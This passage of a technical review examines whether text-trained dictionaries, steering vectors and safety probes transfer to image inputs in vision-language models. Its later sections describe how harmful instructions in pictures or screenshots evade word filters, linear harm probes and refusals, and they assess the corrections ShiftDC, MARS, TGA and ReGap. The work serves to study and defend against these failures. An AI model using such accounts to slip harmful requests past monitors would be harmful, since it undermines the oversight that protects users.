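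Kravets and colleagues describe the constraint as a beneficial regulariser for LLaMA, but the unconstrained LLaMA models are a weak baseline. With all three encoders, they scored lower on GQA than Gemma-2-2B, a model about a quarter of their size. Training the unconstrained projectors probably went wrong, and the extra loss may have fixed the problem by keeping image token vectors short, since very long vectors produce very large errors. Li and colleagues also improved a Llama model by shortening its image token vectors, without using a dictionary. Training a projector with a simple penalty on vector length would show how much of LLaMA's gain depends on text features.

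### Whether the named features are correct

The constraint roughly tripled the match rate for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B. Kravets and colleagues report a rate of 0.63 on data similar to the training data and 0.58 on 500 images that included sketches, paintings and clip art. The small drop suggests that the projector's mapping generalizes beyond familiar photographs.

A rate of 0.63 means that in 63% of cases, at least one of the three strongest features at a given layer described something in the picture, the same criterion as in the Gemma study. The share of features that were correct could be anywhere from 21%, if only one feature was right in each match, to 63%, if all three were. In the other 37% of cases, none of the three described the picture, so someone reading the top feature on an unfamiliar image would often get a wrong answer.

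A feature can also name an object correctly but activate most strongly at the wrong patch. Using 380 photographs, Kravets and colleagues took the features that named an object in the picture and checked whether the image token with the strongest activation lay inside that object's bounding box.

| Image encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
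| I-JEPA | 70.2% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 64.2% | 26.1% |

CLIP's lowest score may be no better than choosing a patch at random, since a bounding box can easily cover a fifth of a picture. Kravets and colleagues attribute this low score to CLIP's training, which rewards a summary of the whole picture over local detail. Training can't be the full explanation, because the same frozen encoder reached 64.2% with Gemma-2-9B.

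The few CLIP tokens with very long vectors might contribute. Fan and colleagues found such tokens in LLaVA-1.5's encoder, and a long vector can activate a feature most strongly even when its content matches that feature only weakly. Consistent with this, the strongest activations across all layers came from only about five different image tokens per picture with CLIP and about nine with DINOv2. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would show whether CLIP lacks the local information or whether a few tokens mask it.

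### Retraining the dictionary on image tokens

Instead of changing the image tokens, researchers can adapt the dictionary. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, did this for LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with LLaMA-3.1-8B. They started from text dictionaries and continued training them on activations from 50,000 pictures with questions. One version learned only from image positions, another only from text positions, and a third from both. They then compared each feature's direction before and after:

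$$c_f = \cos\left(d_f^{\text{text}},\, d_f^{\text{adapted}}\right)$$

where $d_f$ is the vector that feature $f$ contributes to a reconstruction. Dictionaries adapted on text positions stayed close to the originals at every layer. Those adapted on image positions, or on both, rotated away in the early layers and were closer to the originals again in deeper ones.

This agrees with the late fit in Gemma. The length of the activation vectors alone can't explain it, because Batra and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a fraction of the activations' variance, which removes most of the effect of overall scale. Even after retraining, the error levelled off higher for image positions than for text positions.

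The realignment in deeper layers is weaker evidence, because retraining usually doesn't change the direction of a feature that never activates on image tokens. If deep image tokens use only a small part of the dictionary, the average similarity will be high even if that part fits them poorly. Weighting each feature by how often it activates on image tokens would give a better measure.

The result also seems to conflict with the finding that image tokens never fit in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the experiments differ in training and in what they measure. LLaVA-MORE's training also changed the language model, which could have brought image and text closer together. Because $c_f$ only compares dictionaries with each other, similar feature directions don't guarantee a good reconstruction.

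Batra and colleagues used the dictionaries adapted on text positions for their later experiments because the features in these dictionaries still corresponded to the originals. In PaliGemma 2, 96.4% of the features kept their original direction. Removing selected features only at text positions lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by an average of 10 to 15 points in three models and changed general accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

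The activations of the selected features partly depended on the picture. When Batra and colleagues kept the question but replaced the picture with plain grey, average activation fell by 37% for features for reading text in images and by 8% for spatial features. Text positions can therefore be a good place to look for information from a picture, because their vectors stay close to those the dictionary was trained on. However, the dictionary can only detect information that the model has already copied to those positions, which may depend on the question.

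### How one feature can transfer when the dictionary does not

Reconstruction error measures how much of a vector the whole dictionary explains, but a single feature only has to respond to its own concept. Suppose an image token is

$$h = 3\,d_{\text{cat}} + 10\,q$$

where $d_{\text{cat}}$ is a unit vector that serves as both the input weights and the output direction of a "cat" feature with no offset, and $q$ is a perpendicular unit vector that activates no feature. The "cat" feature has an activation of 3, exactly as it would without $q$. The reconstruction is $3\,d_{\text{cat}}$, so the squared error is 100 out of a total squared length of 109. The dictionary misses 92% of the vector, yet its "cat" feature works perfectly.

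If the projector turned a dog patch into $3\,d_{\text{cat}}$, the dictionary would reconstruct the token perfectly but give it the wrong name. The match rates therefore matter even when training the projector has removed the reconstruction error.

A feature can also be a useful detector but misleading in a list of the strongest features. An offset shared by all image tokens can make the "punctuation" feature stronger than the "cat" feature in every picture, even if the "cat" feature still responds most strongly to cats. Venhoff and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping features that were active on many pictures.

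The best-known example of transfer is a detector of this kind, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024). *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that dictionaries trained only on text can capture concepts shared by text and images. The example shows that a text feature can transfer, but not how many do or how well the dictionary reconstructs image tokens, so it is compatible with the poor early fit in Gemma.

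Rajaram and colleagues trained new dictionaries on a mixture of image and text activations from five layers of LLaVA-NeXT. Human raters examined 25 features from each layer, described the text and images that activated them, and judged whether the descriptions matched. The share of features with the same meaning in text and images increased with depth. Because the dictionaries were trained on images as well as text, this result shows that the model has shared directions, but not that a text-only dictionary would contain them.

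When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the model's image vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, which averaged about five features per token, benchmark scores fell only slightly. A few features per token can therefore preserve much of the useful information in image tokens when the dictionary has learned from such tokens. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, likewise report that features overlap when LLaVA-1.5 processes the same concept as an image and as text, though they call this evidence qualitative and preliminary.

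### Steering answers about pictures

A direction learned from text can also be tested by adding it to a model's activations and checking whether the answers change, which researchers call steering. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this to improve answers about pictures. For each skill, such as counting or judging spatial relations, they collected sentences in which a particular word expressed the concept. Their most successful method ran these sentences through the original text-only model and computed

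$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{concept words}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{other words}})$$

They then added $\alpha v$ to the activations of the vision-language model built on that text model. They chose the layer and the strength $\alpha$ using 500 to 600 questions about pictures, and tested on the remaining 150. The table shows accuracy on spatial relations.

| Model | No steering | Text positions | Image positions | Both |
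|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Steering text positions produced most of the benefit. Steering only those positions gave 11, 6 and 10 more correct answers out of 150, while steering only image positions changed the totals by +4, −1 and +5, differences that could easily be due to chance. For PaliGemma2-3B, Gan and colleagues say that steering both gave the best score, but their results list that score for text positions alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text directions remain useful in a vision-language model, but much weaker evidence that they work on image tokens.

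With the same layer and strength, the directions also improved results on five other image sets by 7.6 points on average. The largest gain was in Idefics3's counting on CLEVR, a set of simple synthetic scenes, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Such a large gain from adding one vector suggests that the model could already count the objects but often failed to use or report the number. Gan and colleagues compared steering with written instructions, which improved results by only 1.0 point on average. A random direction tuned in the same way would be a better control, because picking the best of dozens of settings can improve results by chance.

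In one small experiment, Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange picture and added the "red" direction from a text dictionary to the image positions at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the model's preferred colour word moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. At intermediate strengths, the steering combined with the picture's colour.

Rajaram and colleagues tried to change which object LLaVA-NeXT described by adding text-derived directions at image positions. They computed these directions from either the model's output vectors for two object names or the residual-stream vectors of those names. Neither worked better than random directions, but directions computed from pictures of the two objects worked well. For example, using image-derived directions to steer hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic that was still outdoors.

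They think text directions fail because image tokens resemble text only in later layers, when the model no longer uses them. Their evidence is that setting all image vectors to zero after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were. But a description can be coherent without fitting the picture, so this doesn't show that the model had finished using the image tokens. Vectors from single object names may also represent a concept less accurately than averages over many sentences.

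The two steering studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gan and colleagues strengthened a general skill, mostly at text positions, while Rajaram and colleagues attempted the much harder task of replacing an object's identity at image positions.

Kravets and colleagues tried the same kind of replacement with directions from text dictionaries, changing only the image tokens inside an object's bounding box. They used 100 photographs, and a language model judged the resulting descriptions. The table shows the number of photographs for which the intended object changed or disappeared in the description, including those where the description also gained false details.

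| Models | Replaced, unconstrained | Replaced, constrained | Removed, unconstrained | Removed, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2 | 3 | 87 | 12 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-2B with CLIP | 22 | 11 | 33 | 22 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B with DINOv2 | 1 | 93 | 0 | 82 |

With DINOv2, changing how the projector was trained turned text directions from almost useless into reliable controls. After many of the removals, though, the model described things that weren't in the picture. When a cat was removed from a couch, for instance, it described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. The constraint made steering worse for CLIP with Gemma-2-2B. This fits that pair's poor localisation, since changing the patches inside the box does little if the information about the object is elsewhere.

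These successes show that the constrained model can use text directions at image positions. The failures without the constraint are harder to interpret, because Kravets and colleagues used a steering strength of 10 both with and without it. Adding a vector of fixed length changes the direction of a long vector much less than that of a short one. Gan and colleagues had to adjust for this effect, using strengths of 10 to 60 for dictionary directions in PaliGemma2 and 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose activations are much shorter. Matching the strength to the length of the image tokens would show whether text directions have no effect in the unconstrained models or only need a greater strength.

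## Tests of safety monitors built on text activations

A developer can try to catch harmful requests by filtering the words of the prompt or answer, attaching a probe to the model's activations, or relying on the model's trained tendency to refuse. All three can miss a harmful instruction in a screenshot. The word filter misses it because it doesn't receive the text in the image, so the modality gap plays no part. A guard model that accepts images, such as *OmniGuard* (2025), avoids this problem. Only the probe and the model's refusals depend on the geometry of activations.

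A filter that reads the answer can still work if the answer reveals the harm. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer without seeing the picture. On pictures with harmful content, ECSO raised Molmo2's refusal rate from 17.2% to 73.2%, but InternVL3.5's only from 16.7% to 16.8%.

Most studies of probes and refusals use the activation vector at the final prompt position, just before the model starts its answer. This is a text position, and an image affects it only through attention. The shift an image causes there is therefore a different quantity from the distance or angle between image tokens and text embeddings.

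The position a probe reads also limits what it can detect. When the picture comes before the request, the vectors at image positions don't depend on the request. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. A probe at those positions can't distinguish a user who wants to describe a spoiled dish from one who wants to serve it. The vector at the final position reflects both the picture and the request.

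### Refusals of pictures and of their captions

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 pictures of pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three vision-language models to describe the toxic content of either the picture or the caption, and counted how often the models avoided a toxic response. For guns, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided one for 86.9% of captions but only 5.7% of pictures. The original language models scored about the same on captions as the vision-language models built on them. Training on pictures had therefore preserved the refusals for text without extending them to images.

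To find where refusals begin, Xu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the final position after each layer $j$ and measured how much each word $x$ gained:

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

They took the first layer in which an apology word such as "sorry" gained more than any other word. The prompt had told the model to answer toxic input with "Sorry but I cannot", so the method may partly detect the model following that instruction. As a check, they blocked attention to the toxic words in a caption, five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they blocked it in the layers the method had identified.

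In those layers, the average vector of a picture and the average vector of its caption had a much lower cosine similarity than CLIP gives the same pair. Xu and colleagues conclude that poor alignment keeps these layers from detecting the harm. But CLIP is an unfair standard because its training directly rewards high similarity for matching pairs. The similarity between each picture and an unrelated caption would be a better baseline.

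Xu and colleagues also added the average caption vector to the vector at every image position, which increased refusals, especially in the identified layers. They interpret this as forcing the picture into alignment with text. But the added vector also gives the model a summary of a caption that may name the gun, so refusals would also rise if the model had failed to recognise the gun in the picture. Adding the average of many harmless captions would be a better test, because it would move the picture towards text without naming anything harmful.

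Their proposed fix, called TGA, trains the model to align pictures with captions at every layer. Each training example includes a related text retrieved from a database. With $\bar I_j$, $\bar C_j$ and $\bar R_j$ for the average vectors of the picture, its own caption and the retrieved text at layer $j$, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \left[-\cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j) + \log\left(1 + e^{\cos(\bar R_j, \bar C_j) - \cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j)}\right)\right]$$

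The first term pulls the image towards its caption, and the second penalises the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is.

Averaged over the seven kinds of picture, TGA avoided a toxic response 21.2% of the time, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. The language model itself avoided one 33.8% of the time when given captions. TGA's scores on general picture tests stayed close to those of a comparable LLaVA-1.5. The finished model also receives a retrieved text with each picture, and the database includes 5,000 toxic texts written by another model, so some refusals may be responses to the retrieved text. That text can't explain the whole gain, because TGA still refused more often than LLaVA-1.5 when the text was removed.

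### A text-trained probe on image inputs

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a text-trained harm probe directly on image inputs in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, the only such test found so far. They paired safe and unsafe requests with related pictures, then made text versions by replacing each picture with a caption. For each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they trained a linear classifier on the activations at the final position.

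In the middle layers, classifiers trained on text were about 90% accurate on text but only about 60% accurate on image inputs. At the threshold learned from text, they wrongly flagged about 5% of safe image inputs as unsafe and missed about 70% of unsafe ones.

Zou and colleagues don't report ranking accuracy, and it can't be estimated closely from these error rates. A probe that detects 30% of unsafe inputs with 5% false alarms could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.29 to 0.97. Moving the threshold would almost solve the problem if the AUROC were 0.97, but a value of 0.29 would mean the probe ranks inputs worse than chance.

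A classifier trained directly on the image inputs reached only about 65%, even though it could learn its own threshold and direction. If a constant offset had caused the whole drop from 90%, retraining should have corrected it. Most of the loss must therefore have another cause, such as the model failing to detect the harm or not representing it linearly at the final position.

The captions may also have made the text version easier. The captioning model received the request and was told to describe the picture "based on the request", so it could name the relevant danger. Reading "a homemade bomb on a table" takes a person less work than interpreting the picture, and the same may be true of the model.

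Newer models can carry safety-relevant information to the final token position. Zhang and colleagues built 600 groups of four inputs. Each group paired a safe scene and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one for help with an action. Only the action request in the hazardous scene was unsafe. A rule based on the picture alone or the words alone could rank that input first in at most half the groups. Linear probes on an intermediate layer ranked it first in 95.8% of groups in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% in SmolVLM2-2.2B. These probes were trained on pictures with text, so the result doesn't show whether a probe trained only on text would work.

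High accuracy from a probe trained on image inputs may also reflect differences between datasets. For *OMNIGUARD* (not the guard model of the same name), Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on Molmo-7B's activations, averaged over all positions. They chose layer 22 of 28 because images at that layer were much more similar to their own captions than to other captions. The classifier was 88.3% accurate on harmful image prompts. Its 3,024 harmful training examples came from two safety datasets and its 517 harmless ones from a general test of visual skills, so it could have learned to recognise the source of an example instead of harmful content. The image test sets they describe contain only harmful prompts, so the 88.3% is a detection rate and the false alarm rate is unknown.

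### Correcting the shift

Zou and colleagues also propose a correction, ShiftDC. They compute a safety direction $s$ as the average activation for safe text minus the average for unsafe text. For each image input, the model then writes a caption and processes a text version of the request. If $x_{\text{img}}$ and $x_{\text{cap}}$ are the final-position vectors of the two versions, ShiftDC replaces the first with

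$$\hat x = x_{\text{img}} - \frac{(x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Multiplying both sides by $s$ gives $\hat x \cdot s = x_{\text{cap}} \cdot s$, so the corrected image input gets the same safety score as the caption version. ShiftDC therefore removes any offset along $s$, but it also adds whatever the model identified in the image while writing the caption, so its success can't show which of these two effects mattered.

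On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with pictures, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers from 69.3% to 39.7% when the pictures contained written words. Performance on general visual tests hardly changed. Adding a picture doesn't always weaken refusals. With generated pictures that contained no words, the rate without ShiftDC was 45.4%, slightly below the 49.2% for text-only requests.

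Zou and colleagues found that pictures, even blank ones, move activations towards the safe side. D'Incà and colleagues report the opposite in Gemma3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They computed a refusal direction $d$ from text, as the average activation for requests the model refused minus the average for those it accepted. Safe and unsafe pictures both had a positive component along $d$.

The two studies used different models and different reference points. Zou and colleagues measured positions relative to the text boundary, while the steering method that D'Incà and colleagues first tried measures from zero. Suppose accepted text averages 4 along the refusal direction and refused text averages 8, which puts the boundary at 6. An image input at 5 then has a clearly positive component but still falls on the safe side of the boundary.

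The effect of adding a picture also varies between models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compares how ten models respond to harmful text with and without pictures. Adding a harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of the time with text alone, and adding any picture, even a blank one, raised that rate to between 88% and 99%. A correction that assumes every picture makes a request look safer would not suit both models.

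D'Incà and colleagues estimate the shift without harmful images. They show the model randomly coloured images, average the final-position vectors to get $\mu$, and subtract $\mu$ from the vector $h$ of each new input. If the result has a positive component along $d$, their method, MARS, moves the activation further towards refusal. The step length is the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. They choose the layer using text data and the coloured images.

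Centring made safe and unsafe pictures much easier to tell apart by their cosine similarity to $d$. But subtracting the same vector from every input can't change the order of their projections onto $d$, so for a linear probe it only moves the threshold. The information that separates the pictures must have been present before centring, but a large shared component obscured it in the cosine similarities.

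Centring had a large effect on refusals in two of the three models in which MARS was tested with and without it. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Safe, centred | Safe, not centred | Unsafe, centred | Unsafe, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1.3 | 4.0 | 43.3 | 26.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 7.3 | 99.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 72.8 |

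Without centring, Molmo2 refused almost everything, just as a probe with the wrong threshold flags every picture. With centring, it refused 68.1% of unsafe pictures and 7.3% of safe ones, which is good evidence that a refusal direction learned from text can distinguish between them once the offset is removed. These rates depend on the steering as well as the detection, so they don't measure a monitor's accuracy. MARS also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

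### An offset that a probe would not notice

An offset can affect the model's own refusals even if it leaves a linear probe's score unchanged. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, studied models that accept text, pictures and sound. They computed a refusal direction $r$ by comparing harmful text requests the model refused with those it answered. They then averaged the differences between harmful requests in other forms and their text versions, and removed the part along $r$. They call the remainder $g$ the drift.

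Among inputs with more drift, $r$ separated refused from answered requests less well, and the models answered more of the requests. All the inputs were harmful, so this doesn't measure how well $r$ separates harmful from harmless requests. Each kind of input also had its own typical range of drift, so the trend is partly a comparison between pictures, sound and mixed inputs, which differ in many other ways.

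Subtracting some of the drift is a stronger test. Since $g$ is perpendicular to $r$, this subtraction doesn't change a probe's score along $r$ at that layer. Yet after it, the models gave fewer unsafe answers, and the component along $r$ rose in later layers, more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

Normalisation could explain part of this. Suppose a vector has a component of 1 along the refusal direction and 3 along the drift. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces its refusal component to 0.32. Removing two-thirds of the drift before rescaling makes it 0.71 instead, so the next layer receives a stronger refusal signal even though the refusal component before rescaling is still 1.

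Guo and colleagues use this response in a method called ReGap. The method makes a small trial correction, measures how much the refusal component rises in a later layer, and applies a larger correction if the rise exceeds a threshold. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers to harmful image requests from Omni-SafetyBench and accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original | Unsafe answers, ReGap | MMMU-Pro, original | MMMU-Pro, ReGap |
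|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% | 17.1% | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% | 30.6% | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 50.6% |

On MM-SafetyBench, ReGap reduced MiniCPM-o-4.5's share of unsafe answers only from 69.8% to 65.4%. The drift came from a separate part of the benchmark.

$g$ also may not contain only the effect of modality. If the model recognises a harmful request less clearly in a picture than in text, the average difference between the two includes that loss of recognition. Subtracting $g$ would then add part of the model's usual representation of harmful text. The weaker response to harmless requests suggests that the correction does more than push every input towards refusal. Computing the drift from pairs of harmless inputs would separate the two effects better.

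### Other reasons for failure

Models may answer harmful image requests because their safety training contained few of them. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on VLGuard, a dataset of images paired with safe and unsafe requests, the model's rate of unsafe answers to image requests fell from 82.1% to 34.1%. The rate for video requests, which VLGuard does not cover, rose from 65.6% to 72.8%. Training on the relevant type of input helps, but it could work partly by changing the geometry, so this result doesn't rule out the modality gap as a cause.

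Sometimes the model doesn't recognise the harm. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* attributes higher refusal rates for pictures of harmful text to the model reading the words, and finds that the model refuses more often when it can read more of the text. Harm that arises only from combining a picture with a caption is harder to recognise. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that vision-language models detect it poorly without special training, and that trained detectors often fail on new data. One detector's macro F1 was 80.8% on its training dataset but 47.3% and 49.8% on two others.

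Benchmarks can also make a probe look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues perfectly separated the safe and unsafe examples in MMSafeAware using only simple colour statistics of the pictures. They then built pairs in which a harmless and a harmful request shared the same photograph. A probe still had an AUROC of 0.96 when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, because the wording alone distinguished the requests. A probe that learns such clues from text may fail on pictures simply because the clues are missing.

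A probe can fail on a new benchmark even when both benchmarks contain pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the average vector at image positions, set the threshold for 5% false alarms, and applied them to another benchmark, where the false alarm rate rose as high as 79.5%. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%, but AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.67. At this false alarm rate, the probes caught at most about 15% of harmful inputs, compared with 30% to 41% for probes trained on the target benchmark and tested on new pictures. The probes had been trained on image positions, so a difference between image and text vectors can't explain the failure.

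Thresholds also fail to transfer between text datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes kept a similar AUROC on later versions of the same language model, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35°. But a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and on a separate set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. If a text-trained probe has the wrong threshold for images, some of the error may therefore come from the change of dataset rather than the switch from text to images.

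None of these studies isolates the modality gap as the cause of monitor failure. The centring experiment comes closest, because randomly coloured images contain nothing harmful to recognise, and subtracting their average corrected most of the excess refusals in two models. But it removes an offset at the final text position, and D'Incà and colleagues didn't test whether that offset depends on the distance or angle between image tokens and text embeddings. *Internal Activation Revision* (2025) attributes differences in the accuracy of safety probes to the mismatch between text-only and multimodal inputs, but that mismatch can include differences in content, wording and recognition as well as geometry.
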